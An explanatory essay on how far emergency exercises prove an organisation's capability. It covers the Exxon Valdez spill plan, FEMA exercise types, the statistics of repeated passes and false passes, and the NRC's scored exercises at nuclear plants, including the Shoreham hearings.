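# Drills, Exercises and Performance Tests as Evidence of Emergency Capability

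## What exercises are and what a written plan cannot show

Emergency exercises are rehearsals in which an organisation acts out, or talks through, its response to an accident, attack or disaster. Operators of nuclear power plants, oil platforms and chemical works hold them, as do hospitals, fire services and governments. Some hold them only for practice, and others because a regulator or accrediting body wants evidence that they could cope with an emergency. These industries have long faced the question of how much a successful exercise proves, and companies that build advanced AI systems now face it too.

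Severe emergencies are rare, so an organization's record may not show how it would handle one. People can judge a city fire service by its record because it fights fires every week, but a nuclear plant may run for forty years without a serious accident. Jackson and McKay (2011) say in *Preparedness Exercises 2.0* that simulated incidents matter most for rare or very large events because responders are unlikely to meet the particular difficulties of such events in their daily work.

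Such an organisation does have an emergency plan, a written account of who will do what in an emergency and with which equipment. An outsider may learn little from a plan, even a long and officially approved one. The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had written emergency procedures when it burned in 1988 and 167 people died.

### A plan against events

*Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) is a well-documented comparison of a plan with what followed. The sociologist Lee Clarke went to Alaska in July 1989, four months after the supertanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of crude oil. The first response fell to Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil firms. Its 248-page plan, which regulators had accepted, was perhaps two-thirds maps and equipment lists. At the state's insistence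 and over Alyeska's objections, the plan included two pages on a spill of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons), somewhat smaller than the real one. The planners assumed a five-knot wind, good visibility, flawless communications and full coordination between agencies. They expected booms, the floating barriers that hold oil in place, to reach the ship within five hours.

However carefully someone had read that plan, they could not have known:

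- whether the people in it knew their roles. A state official woke Alyeska's president by radio-telephone from the stricken ship. The president allegedly found the alarm hard to believe and went back to sleep.
- whether the equipment was ready. The only barge that could carry the boom was due for replacement, and its 7,000 feet of boom were off the vessel. Alaska had 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks oil into fine particles, against a need of nearly 500,000.
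- how long each step would take. Reloading held the barge up by 10 hours. Alyeska's full crew took at least 14 hours to reach the ship, which had no boom around it for another 21.
- whether separate organisations could work together. At least five plans covered the spill, from national, regional and state authorities, the Coast Guard and Alyeska, and on some accounts the confusion among all these bodies delayed the dispersant.
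- whether anyone would take a costly decision. One official compared the first days with an airline pilot who loses an engine and radios the chief executive for instructions.

Clarke's informants disagreed about how much the delay mattered. Some thought a quick crew could have contained the slick during two days of calm water, before 70-mile-an-hour winds arrived. Clarke doubted that any amount of boom would have held so much oil. An unannounced call-out that month would have revealed within the hour that the barge was empty. But if Clarke was right, the exercise would have shown that the oil could not be collected only if its designers had also dropped the plan's assumptions of fair weather and optimistic recovery rates.

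### From the conference table to the field

The standard American vocabulary for exercises comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its manual, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), divides seven types of exercise into two groups.

Participants in discussion-based exercises do not deploy staff or equipment. A seminar informs people about a plan, a workshop produces or revises one, and in a game teams make decisions under rules. The best-known type is the tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through a scenario. In the simplest form, the facilitator describes an emergency and the group works through a list of problems. *Exercise Descriptions*, from FEMA's training course, also describes a more advanced form in which messages change the scenario during the discussion.

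The first type of operations-based exercise is the drill, which practises one function or procedure, such as evacuating a building. In a functional exercise, managers and command staff run a whole response in real time, but the movement of crews and vehicles is usually simulated. In a full-scale exercise, real people and equipment respond in real time, often from several organisations at once. The names vary between countries. *Crisis exercises*, a paper by Rouse and Parker for the oil spill industry, compares five official lists, and the British government's planning college uses "live exercise" for what FEMA calls a full-scale exercise.

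Each step up this ladder costs more and requires participants to imagine less. Jackson and McKay specify what the lower steps miss. Participants in a tabletop exercise cannot discover that a truck will not start, or that crews take twice as long to deploy as the planners assumed. A tabletop scenario can also omit the contradictory reports that confuse commanders in real disasters, in which case the players' good decisions do not show how they would decide amid that confusion. A drill tests one function in isolation, so it misses faults that arise where that function depends on another. When a problem does not appear in such an exercise, the exercise's design may be the only reason.

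An invented example shows how the larger exercises run. A cold-storage warehouse chills its rooms with ammonia, a toxic gas. Under its plan, if gas escapes, the shift supervisor sounds the alarm, closes the main valve, telephones the fire brigade and counts the staff at the gate. The managers announce a full-scale exercise for Tuesday morning. If they had kept the time and scenario from the staff, it would be a no-notice exercise. At ten o'clock a controller, who runs the scenario and feeds in events, hands the supervisor a card with the message that the gas detector in the east room has gone off. Exercise staff call this card an inject. The controller has a list of injects, each with its time and the action the players should take. At 10:15 the controller delivers a second one, with the message that two people are missing. An evaluator, who judges the response, times it with a stopwatch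 and notes that the alarm sounded within a minute, that the supervisor then spent nine minutes looking for the key to the valve room, and that the fire brigade's number in the plan rang in an office that had closed.

Afterwards the evaluators write an after-action report, which records what went wrong in an exercise or emergency and the corrections to be made. Here the corrections are a spare key and a new telephone number, each with a person responsible and a date. Such reports are routine in American government. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress passed a 2006 law requiring FEMA to run a national exercise programme "to test and evaluate" the country's emergency plans. In a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official gazette, FEMA estimated that 253 state, local and tribal governments would submit 471 exercise documents a year, including after-action reports,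 each taking about 31 hours' work.

In the warehouse exercise, with fire engines waiting outside, the controller might tell the supervisor where the key is. HSEEP rules allow controllers to prompt players to keep an exercise moving, and the hint would be sensible, since otherwise nobody would get to practise the head count. But the evaluator's sheet might then record a closed valve, when in a real emergency the valve would have stayed open.

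### Training, fault-finding and proof

Jackson and McKay list five goals for exercises: planning, coordination between agencies, public education, training and evaluation. They add that because exercises are expensive, sponsors sometimes expect one to serve several goals at once. When an exercise is meant to serve as evidence, three purposes need to be kept separate: training the players, finding faults, and proving capability to an outsider such as a regulator.

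Exercises can be used to train people, find faults or prove capability, and each purpose calls for a different design. A trainer wants a scenario that the players can just about manage, and will stop to explain a mistake and repeat the difficult part. Someone looking for faults wants difficult conditions, such as a dead radio and an absent supervisor, because failures are useful results. Jackson and McKay compare this to engineers running a component very hot so that it fails sooner. A regulator who wants proof needs an ordinary crew on an ordinary day, without hints, and a standard that everyone agreed beforehand, while the organisation being tested mostly wants to pass.

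Designing an exercise for one purpose also spoils its results for another. If the designers write a radio failure into the scenario, they learn how the players cope without a radio but not how often radios fail. If they load the players far beyond the plan's capacity, a collapse may be poor evidence of how the same team would manage a smaller emergency. Rouse and Parker's rule is that only competent people can test arrangements, because when novices fail, nobody can tell whether the plan was bad or the players had never learned it. They advise giving each exercise a single purpose, because no budget will make one exercise serve several needs. When organisations treat a training event as proof of capability, or bring the habits of training into a test, they create one of the opportunities for gaming tests.

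### Three views of what exercises are for

Many legislators and auditors hold that demonstrated performance should be the main proof of readiness. The 2006 law required exercises to be as realistic as practicable, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has wanted them to stress response systems "to the breaking point if possible." Jackson and McKay make a more cautious case based on response reliability, which they define as the probability that a response system will deliver a stated level of capability at a future incident. Suppose a town plans to feed 1,000 evacuees for a week. Poor coordination between agencies might cut that to 900, and several faults together to 600. An evaluator who counts the meals served in an exercise learns something that reading the plan could not show. But an exercise is only one observation, and a fault that occurs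 in only some emergencies may not occur during it, so Jackson and McKay would pool the results of a whole programme of exercises with the record of real incidents. They also concede that it is not always clear what a completed exercise has demonstrated, or how much.

Many people who run exercises think of them chiefly as a means of learning, and fear that scoring would destroy that value. Players who expect a mark have reason to hide their confusion, and managers who expect a published result have reason to choose a scenario they can handle. In keeping with this view, FEMA advises tabletop facilitators to remind players that they are in a "no-fault environment." Rouse and Parker say that where people fear losing face, exercises "play safe", with scenarios that stay within the organisation's existing capacity and finish neatly in eight hours, so that success is virtually guaranteed. They still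 want standards, but measurable ones, and feedback in milder words, with "working towards" in place of "needs improvement". Their own evidence, however, suggests that much of the intended learning did not happen. Britain's planning college reviewed 24 exercises and emergencies since 2005 and found the same weaknesses, above all in communication and awareness of the situation, recurring over more than 13 years. The review gives no way to tell whether scoring would have helped.

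Lee Clarke argues that many emergency plans mainly reassure the public. In University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, written during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, Clarke recalls discovering in the library at Valdez, Alaska, that the town had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill, and telling an interviewee that the industry's plans "read like fantasy documents." *Mission Improbable*, the 1999 book built around that phrase, argues that when organisations must plan for disasters nobody has experienced, managers and experts make promises they have no grounds to make, and use them to convince audiences that dangerous systems are under control. Oil planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them with little change to a huge one. Alyeska's planners expected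 to recover half of a 200,000-barrel spill at sea. Clarke would call 20 per cent a success, and says that responders have never managed it on open water. According to Clarke, regulators in Alaska and the Gulf approved the plans without requiring realistic tests of the equipment.

Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, points out that Clarke does not dismiss planning and includes disasters that realistic planning made less severe. Regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups all push organisations to produce fantasy plans, and Clarke does not treat the plans as a plot by executives. Guillén's main complaint is that Clarke wavers over whether such plans have no effect or do harm. Guillén suspects they do harm, because people who believe a good plan exists may become less watchful and put less into prevention.

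Clarke's evidence concerns documents, so applying the argument to exercises takes a further step. An exercise is harder to fake than a plan because it shows whether a real barge arrives. But people write exercise scenarios too, and if they copy the plan's light winds and flawless radios, they will successfully rehearse something that could not happen. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that the "lessons learned" reports that follow real disasters are often fantasy documents, which officials produce to prove that somebody has done something. An after-action report with every correction marked complete could be another fantasy document, so someone would still have to check the corrections, for example by looking for the spare key at the warehouse.

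## How much a passed test can prove

Suppose the ammonia warehouse has a spare key cut, corrects the fire brigade's number and repeats the exercise, and the supervisor closes the valve within the time limit. A year later the staff pass again. How strongly these results suggest that the staff would cope with a real leak depends on how many times they have passed, how easily an unprepared site could have passed, how the staff behave when nobody is watching, and how closely the real leak resembles the simulated one.

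### Counting passes

Treat each exercise as a trial in which the response has some fixed probability p of failing. The chance of n passes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long run of passes takes a lot of luck, and by convention statisticians rule out any value of p that would need luck worse than one in twenty. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest failure probability that the record leaves open, which statisticians call the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound:

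p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Two passes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 78 per cent. A warehouse that would mishandle that share of leaks still has a one-in-twenty chance of passing both tests.

| Passes in a row, with no failures | Highest failure probability still open |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

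The bound is roughly 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is then close to −p. After ten passes, this approximation gives 30 per cent and the exact figure is 26 per cent, while after 59 passes the figures nearly agree. After two passes, the approximation gives 150 per cent, which is impossible for a probability, so small samples need the full formula.

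At one exercise a year, the warehouse would need 59 years without a failure to bring the bound below 5 per cent. Organisations that respond to emergencies every day can gather evidence faster. An American standard for professional fire services requires at least 90 per cent of deployments to fires to meet set response times, according to *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010). A busy brigade can check itself against that standard from its call records. An organisation that has only exercises as evidence would need 29 without a failure to show the same 90 per cent.

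The warehouse's true failure rate may be far below the bound, but a regulator deciding whether to rely on the warehouse has reason to care about the worst case.

The formula also holds only if p stays the same throughout and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in another. Exercises often break both conditions. If the best shift runs through the same leak twenty times in an afternoon, the managers have something closer to one test of that shift than twenty tests of the warehouse. Staff learn between exercises, which may make them better at handling leaks or only at handling this scenario. Staff also leave, so the people who passed a test five years ago may now work elsewhere.

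Pooling results across sites doesn't solve this problem. If 59 warehouses each take one test and all pass, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than one in twenty warehouses of that kind would fail it. But the inspector still has only one pass as evidence about any particular warehouse. The same goes for mock attacks on nuclear sites, where a few sites can be weak even if the overall pass rate is good.

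Outside knowledge helps more. People assessing the warehouse already know something about valves, and the manufacturer may have records of thousands of closures. The managers can also test parts of the response cheaply and often: 59 calls to the fire brigade's number would take a morning. If an engineer judged all this evidence to be worth twenty clean exercises, two more passes would bring the total to 22 and lower the bound to about 13 per cent. But nearly all of that improvement comes from the engineer's judgement, and for an inspector who does not accept it, the bound is still 78 per cent. Reliable parts also do not guarantee a reliable response. If a response has five steps that each work 95 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the whole response works only 77 per cent of the time, before counting faults in the handovers between steps.

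### The false pass

A site can pass a test and then fail in a real emergency. This is a false pass, which we have so far counted as a success. How much a pass proves depends on how often false passes happen, and we can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The figures here are assumptions to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured them. Suppose half of 200 sites are capable, meaning they would cope in a real emergency. A capable site passes a test 95 per cent of the time. An incapable site passes a scripted test, whose participants know what is coming, 60 per cent of the time, because staff have had time to rehearse the right answers. It passes a no-notice test only 15 per cent of the time.

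| Result | Capable sites | Incapable sites | Chance that a site with this result is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a scripted test | 95 | 60 | 61% |
| Failed a scripted test | 5 | 40 | 11% |
| Passed a no-notice test | 95 | 15 | 86% |
| Failed a no-notice test | 5 | 85 | 6% |

If an inspector is 50 per cent confident that an organisation has an emergency capability, seeing it pass a scripted exercise raises that confidence to 61 per cent, which is hardly worth the cost of the exercise. Seeing it pass a no-notice exercise raises the inspector's confidence from 50 to 86 per cent.

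A failed test changes an inspector's estimate of a site's capability more than a passed test does. A capable site is 1.6 times as likely as an incapable one to pass the scripted test, but an incapable site is eight times as likely as a capable one to fail it. This is because many incapable sites pass and very few capable ones fail. For the no-notice test, the ratios are about six for a pass and seventeen for a failure. So even a heavily scripted exercise can provide useful evidence that a site is incapable, and a site that fails when its staff knew the questions in advance deserves close scrutiny.

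This asymmetry depends on capable sites rarely failing, and a severe enough test reverses it. If designers push responders to the breaking point, as American auditors have wanted, capable sites might pass half the time and incapable ones 5 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the belief that a site is capable to 91 per cent, while a failure would lower it only to 34 per cent, because many capable sites also fail. The starting belief matters as well. An inspector who was 90 per cent sure that a site was capable before it failed the scripted test should still think it slightly more likely than not to be capable.

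Repeating a scripted test provides less evidence than independent tests would, because an incapable site that passes because its staff know the script will pass next year for the same reason. Three independent passes would raise belief that a site is capable from 50 to about 80 per cent. In the extreme case, where the same 60 incapable sites pass every time, belief stays at 61 per cent however often the inspector repeats the exercise.

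Inspectors cannot look up how often incapable sites pass a test, because that would require knowing which sites are incapable, and emergencies rarely reveal this. The closest substitute is to compare the results of an easy check with those of a demanding one. *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, a 2008 paper by RAND scientist Brian Jackson, cites such a comparison. Researchers asked 19 local health departments whether they had a process for answering urgent calls at any hour, and 18 said yes. When the researchers tested them, only two departments consistently met the standard, so at least 16 of the 18 had passed the questionnaire without consistently meeting it. The sample was small and chosen for convenience, and a questionnaire is a weaker check than an exercise, so the figure does not show how often exercises mislead.

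Beerens (2021), in *Improving disaster response evaluations*, reviewed the scientific literature and evaluation practice in the Netherlands and concluded that it was unclear whether evaluations of exercises achieved their purpose, or how they contributed to preparedness. Most of the evaluation documents did not justify their methods. An inspector reading one of those documents would struggle to say what a pass meant, let alone how often an unprepared organisation would have passed.

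### How people work when someone is watching

Even an unscripted exercise can produce a false pass, because people try harder when they know that an inspector is in the building. Psychologists who study work distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they are trying their best, from typical performance, which is what they do on an ordinary day. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli set out this distinction for job performance in 1988 and listed three conditions for a maximum-performance situation, all of which an announced full-scale exercise meets: people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough for them to keep their attention on it.

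When everyone is trying hard, differences in results come mostly from differences in ability. For example, DuBois and colleagues found in 1993 that supermarket cashiers' scores for general mental ability predicted their top speed at processing goods slightly better than their usual speed.

In *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007), Klehe and Anderson tested whether people really try harder under maximum-performance conditions. They had students spend an hour and a half looking up prices on the websites of two competing hardware retailers, with the quick-search function blocked so that the work would soon become tedious. Eight students walked out, most complaining of boredom. The 138 who provided usable data kept more closely to the task, worked harder and persisted more during the maximum-performance condition. Their results in that condition were less closely related to how hard they tried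 and more closely related to their knowledge and skill.

People's performance on a watched test is loosely related to their performance on ordinary days. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), which pooled earlier studies, put the correlation at 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both kinds of performance follow a bell curve, someone in the better half on a watched test has about a 64 per cent chance of being in the better half on ordinary days, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

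These studies concern individuals doing routine jobs, but a real ammonia leak, like an evaluation, makes people concentrate. Once they hear the alarm and believe it, they will probably try as hard as they would for an evaluator, perhaps harder. An announced exercise may therefore give a fair picture of effort during the first hour of a real response. It gives a much worse picture of how diligently people did their routine work before the alarm, such as whether anyone was looking at the detector panel, whether the key was on its hook, or whether Alyeska's barge had its boom aboard. It also leaves out long emergencies, when tired people must keep working for weeks and the third of Sackett's conditions no longer holds.

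A good argument for no-notice exercises is that they test the equipment, the rota and the telephone list in their everyday condition. The staff know they are under test once the evaluators appear, so they try harder, but they would also try harder in a real emergency.

### Response reliability

A pass or fail result also does not show how large an emergency the organisation was tested on. A fire brigade that can handle a small leak may be overwhelmed by a large one, so it has no single probability of coping. Response reliability, the measure Jackson and McKay favour, therefore gives a separate probability for each size of emergency, up to the largest the plan covers. Jackson first proposed it in the 2008 paper.

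If a city plans to evacuate an apartment building with one bus and no spare, and the bus has a 20 per cent chance of breaking down, the plan is at best 80 per cent reliable, however well the driver knows the route. With four buses, losing one cuts capacity by a quarter and may only delay the evacuation. But the delay can still be a complete failure if a hurricane arrives before the evacuation is finished.

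The 2010 study turned this into a method, borrowing from an engineering technique called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. A failure mode is a way a part can go wrong. Analysts first map the response, writing down each task and what it depends on. They then list what could go wrong with each task and estimate how likely each fault is and how much it would hurt the response as a whole. A fault may stop everything or only reduce capacity, and one that halts the work in the last hour does less damage than the same fault at the start.

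Jackson and colleagues worked through an imaginary case. An organisation has 300 responders, each able to give a medical treatment to about five people in the time available, so its plan promises 1,500 treatments. They listed ten failure modes and gave each one an invented probability and severity. Among them:

- Calls from worried people who need no treatment swamp the telephone lines. This is likely (5 to 10 per cent) and serious, costing 10 to 20 per cent of capacity.
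- A key leader is away. This is less likely (2 to 5 per cent), but it disrupts five separate tasks, from receiving the first notification to sending responders out.
- Someone has used the stored supplies and not replaced them. This has less than a 1 per cent chance of happening, and it ends the response before it begins.

They then simulated the response 1,000 times for each combination of faults. Even with no faults, the simulated system averaged about 1,450 treatments and reached the promised 1,500 in about one run in ten. With all ten faults possible, reliability stayed close to 100 per cent for small emergencies, because spare capacity absorbed most faults, and began to fall noticeably at around 1,000 victims, two-thirds of the planned maximum.

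On the invented figures, a single exercise would also reveal little. If we take the middle of each probability range and treat the faults as independent, there is about a 65 per cent chance that none of the ten would occur in one perfectly realistic exercise. One or other of the two faults that stop the response altogether would occur about once in fifty exercises. Ten clean exercises would give an inspector good reason to think well of the organisation, but almost no information about whether its supply cupboard was empty. A person with a torch could find that out in a minute, so inspection is better than exercise for detecting rare and fatal faults of this kind.

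The RAND team applied the method to the response to a chlorine leak, using 70 after-action reports on 65 operations, all but two of which were real incidents. They could count how often different kinds of fault appeared, but the reports gave too little detail on how much damage each fault had done for the team to draw a reliability curve for a real response. They thought a small change in what the reports record would help a good deal.

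The method also has problems in principle. It treats each fault separately, so it can miss cases where many small faults together make a response fail. It also accounts poorly for people. A simple list of faults overstates the risk of failure because good responders improvise around them. The working relationships that hold several agencies together weaken as staff move on, and no diagram shows this. Even so, an inspector learns more from a list of faults with rough probabilities than from a certificate that the organisation held an exercise.

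### Emergencies that no exercise simulated

This arithmetic applies only to emergencies like those in the exercises. Jackson (2008) points out that evacuating 50 people in one bus does not show that the same organisation could evacuate a medium-sized city, a task a thousand times larger. The imaginary medical team would almost certainly pass an exercise with 500 volunteers, and the inspector would learn almost nothing about how it would cope with 1,400.

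A larger emergency may also change who responds. In the first hours, local responders work alone and run short of people and supplies. When regional and national help arrives, those shortages ease, and the problem becomes coordinating agencies that seldom work together. An exercise for the local brigade tests only the first stage of this response.

Some faults come from the disaster itself. High winds bring down radio antennas, floods close roads, and responders stay home because their own families are in danger. An exercise on an ordinary day includes these faults only if its designers write them into the scenario.

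Pooling the results of different exercises, as Jackson and McKay recommend, can provide evidence about a wider range of emergencies. If a hazardous-materials team does badly in a chemical-attack exercise because nobody can reach the commander, the same communications fault would hurt the response to a hurricane. Planners who record the underlying fault can combine evidence from very different scenarios. They do not need to rehearse every possible disaster, as long as their exercises together could reveal every important fault.

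Repeating exercises can prove only so much if they leave out some kinds of emergency. Suppose that a site's exercises never simulate 30 per cent of the emergencies it may face, and that performance in exercises carries over perfectly to the other 70 per cent. After 59 clean passes, the site can claim a failure rate below 5 per cent in the emergencies its exercises cover. It has no evidence about the rest, so its record is still consistent with failing in about a third of all emergencies. A sixtieth pass on the same scenarios would barely change that figure.

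## Scored emergency exercises at nuclear power plants

In the United States, a company must hold an emergency exercise before its nuclear plant may run at full power, and another every two years after that. Every quarter, it also reports a score from its drills to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. The NRC has had more than forty years to work out what a good exercise is evidence of, and critics have taken it to court over its answer.

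The system dates from March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Until then, state and local governments wrote emergency plans for the land around nuclear plants voluntarily, if at all. A presidential commission found that the response outside the plant was "dominated by an atmosphere of almost total confusion." The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit recounted this history in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984).

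In 1980 the NRC adopted a rule that it would not license a power reactor unless it found "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency. Emergency plans had to meet sixteen standards, one of which required companies to hold periodic exercises and drills and correct the faults these revealed. A new plant also needed a full-scale exercise in the year before its first full-power licence, covering as much of the plans as possible without requiring the public to take part.

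The NRC sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable assurance." It calculates how likely reactor accidents are but normally leaves emergency response out of those calculations, as it explained in the Federal Register in 2011. An inspector therefore has no target failure rate to compare with a plant's record. The phrase "can and will" also covers both ability and future action. An exercise is fairly direct evidence that people can carry out a plan, but whether they will do so in a future emergency is a prediction.

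The NRC also relies on exercises when a company applies to run a plant beyond its original licence. It does not review the emergency plan again, because it reasons that its standards and required exercises keep plans adequate throughout a plant's life, even if the population around the plant changes.

### The fight over exercise results

In 1982 the NRC removed exercise results from its licensing hearings, where members of the public could challenge them. It still required the exercise, but wanted companies to hold it close to the start of operation, when the results would mean more, without keeping a hearing open to argue about them. It offered to reopen a hearing if an exercise exposed a fundamental defect in how a plan was conceived, but not for problems that reflected only preparedness on that particular day.

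The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued the NRC and won in the D.C. Circuit by two votes to one. The Atomic Energy Act gave interested parties the right to a hearing on any issue material to a licence, and the NRC admitted that it relied on exercise results when deciding whether to issue one. According to the court, these two points decided most of the case.

The NRC also argued that an exercise was a kind of final test, like the leak test of a reactor's containment building, and that such tests are done without hearings. The court thought the two were quite different, because technicians judge a leak test by comparing a reading with a preset limit. In an exercise, observers from several agencies watch police, firefighters, medical staff and volunteers work together, and the NRC has to weigh their accounts, which may conflict. The court added that local people might know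 as much as the NRC's staff about whether a community's plan would work.

Judge MacKinnon dissented. He thought the NRC could reasonably treat exercises like its other final checks, since it had to make only a prediction about the plans. He also thought that hearings so late in the process would cause expensive delays at plants that were almost ready to run.

The majority's comparison still applies to many exercises offered as proof of emergency capability. Unless someone has fixed a criterion in advance, a "pass" is the observers' judgement, and outsiders have good reason to ask how they reached it. But the court let the NRC hold a short hearing just before a plant opened and limit it to fundamental defects, so lawyers then had to decide which defects were fundamental.

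### Shoreham

State and local governments opposed the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, so its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, became the first applicant to take on emergency planning for the surrounding area itself. It staffed a response organisation with its own employees and contractors and tested it in an exercise on 13 February 1986.

FEMA evaluated the February 1986 emergency exercise for the Shoreham plant but gave no overall verdict because the state and local governments had not taken part. Its witnesses later testified that the verdict would have been negative. The deficiencies FEMA reported included a slow response to a traffic obstruction, according to the NRC's *FEMA Post Exercise Report for Shoreham Emergency Exercise of February 13, 1986* (1986). FEMA also reported that a shortage of copying machines at the emergency news centre left reporters without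 printed copies of the emergency broadcasts.

Three administrative judges heard evidence on the exercise from March to June 1987. Thirty-four witnesses testified, and the transcript ran to 8,694 pages. The NRC had confined the dispute to "fundamental flaws", meaning defects that would preclude a finding of reasonable assurance. The company wanted the judges to apply a stricter test with three conditions:

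- In a real emergency, the flaw would have substantially affected public health and safety.
- It was pervasive, and did not amount to a few isolated mistakes.
- The company could not readily correct it with more training, new equipment or some other reliable method.

The judges accepted the first condition, and accepted the second to the extent that it excluded minor problems on the day of the exercise. They rejected the third in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision (Emergency Plan Exercise)* (1988). They reasoned that the difficulty of fixing a flaw affected only how much work the company had to do, and that the public lacked protection until the flaw was fixed, however easy the repair.

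The judges found fundamental flaws that barred a full-power licence until the company corrected them. Most concerned communication. Staff failed to pass messages properly inside the response organisation, the public received confusing and conflicting information, and the media received wrong information. The judges also found flaws in training and in how promptly the company sent people to direct traffic. They had ruled in an earlier decision that the exercise was too narrow to meet the NRC's requirements.

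One part of the exercise timed the backup for failed warning sirens, but nobody had settled beforehand what time would count as a failure, and the parties disagreed about the results. The company had 89 sirens, and if one failed, drivers with loudspeakers were supposed to warn the people around it. FEMA tested this once at each of three staging areas, and the drivers took 70, 78 and 90 minutes. The slowest had covered only about half of the assigned area in that time. FEMA called the times excessive but recorded them in a category for problems that do not affect public health and safety. The plant's opponents said the limit was 45 minutes, and the company answered that the NRC had set no limit.

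Later in 1988 the NRC's appeal board adopted a narrower definition, close to the one the company had proposed. A flaw was fundamental only if an essential element of the plan had failed and the company would have to revise the plan significantly to fix it. This definition makes sense for judging the plan but less sense for judging whether the public would be safe, because drivers who fail for lack of training leave people just as uninformed as drivers with a bad plan. Shoreham never entered commercial operation.

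### How inspectors judge an exercise

The company writes the scenario for the exercise it holds every two years. About 45 days beforehand, its staff go through the scenario with NRC inspectors and FEMA. The inspectors check that the events are credible and challenging, and that the company has not recently used a very similar scenario. These rules come from the NRC's *Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review* (2026). The NRC does not make the scenario public until the exercise is over. In 2006 it told its staff to work on scenarios that would not "precondition" participants, meaning teach them what to expect. Since the attacks of September 2001, the NRC has required at least one exercise every eight years to simulate an assault on the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness – Re-HAB*.

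During the exercise, a crew in a replica control room must notice the problem and rate its severity on a fixed scale of emergency classes. The crew must then notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring the emergency. If the simulated accident becomes severe enough, the company recommends protective action, such as evacuating people downwind. Meanwhile, other staff open separate centres for engineering advice, repairs, overall command and dealing with the press.

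The NRC judges the company that runs the plant, and FEMA judges the state and local governments. The NRC then combines FEMA's advice with its own observations to decide whether there is still reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken in a radiological emergency. The NRC's inspection takes 80 to 85 hours under its *Exercise Evaluation* (2026).

NRC inspectors concentrate on whether the company can find its own mistakes. They record what they see but don't share it until the company has finished its critique and senior managers have reviewed it. They then compare the critique with their own observations. If the company missed a weakness that the inspectors noticed, both the weakness and the omission can count against it. *Fission Stories #99*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes an example from the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. During an exercise,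 staff sent outside authorities a form stating that no radiation had escaped, although a release was under way in the scenario. The company's critique did not catch the error. The NRC proposed a "White" finding, the second-lowest of four grades of severity (Green, White, Yellow and Red).

Several NRC rules address problems like those that spoiled the warehouse exercise. If a controller's hint hides a weakness, inspectors can treat the hint as a failure in itself. If a notification is late because the company let its telephone list go out of date, they treat that as a failure to comply. They also cannot assume that a company has fixed an old problem just because one well-drilled team got it right.

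The NRC can require the company to hold another exercise, called a remedial exercise, if:

- too many players knew the scenario in advance, for instance because they had recently practised most of it;
- the scenario, or the way the controllers ran it, gave players no chance to show the key skills;
- the players' performance gave the NRC no basis for concluding that they had kept up those skills.

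This list is sensible because most of its items allow the NRC to reject an exercise as uninformative even when everyone performed well. The exercises still involve some simulation. Repair teams cannot operate real reactor equipment, and they do not have to put on protective gear if they can show where it is and how to wear it. When the company and the local governments hold their parts of the exercise on different days, company staff may play the local officials on the telephone.

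### A score near the ceiling

Between these exercises, the NRC relies on the drill and exercise performance indicator, the percentage of emergency classifications, notifications and protective recommendations that a plant's staff made accurately and on time in drills, exercises and real events over the past two years. Companies do most of the scoring themselves, and inspectors check it. A score of 90 per cent or more is Green, and the company deals with any problems itself. A score below 90 is White, and one below 70 is Yellow, the lowest band because this indicator has no Red, with more NRC involvement at each step.

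The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains where the thresholds came from. NRC staff reviewed reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997 and assumed that each exercise had contained ten scored actions. They counted an action as a success if the inspectors had reported no problem with it. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 attempts, a success rate of 96 per cent. To allow for normal variation, the staff subtracted the square root of the success rate, 9.7 points, and rounded the result up from 87 to 90.

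They conceded that this might not be rigorous, and it isn't. The NRC's planners expected a typical plant to make about 60 scored attempts a year, or 120 over the two years. If the attempts were independent, chance would move the score of a 96 per cent plant by only a point or two. The 90 per cent line therefore rests on the judgement of a group of federal, state and industry experts that it was a high but achievable standard.

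If a plant's staff fail all eight scored actions in one full-scale drill but succeed in the rest of their 120 attempts over two years, the plant scores 93 per cent and stays Green. If that drill had been a real emergency, the staff would have failed every one of those actions. The more drills a company runs, the more averaging hides this kind of failure.

The NRC's staff considered limiting the number of drills that could count, because a company with a falling score could schedule more of them. They decided against a limit and came to see the extra drills as an advantage, since they would make people better at their jobs. That is a good argument if the score is meant to encourage training. The score is weaker as evidence of emergency capability, because it can recover without anyone learning why the bad drill went wrong.

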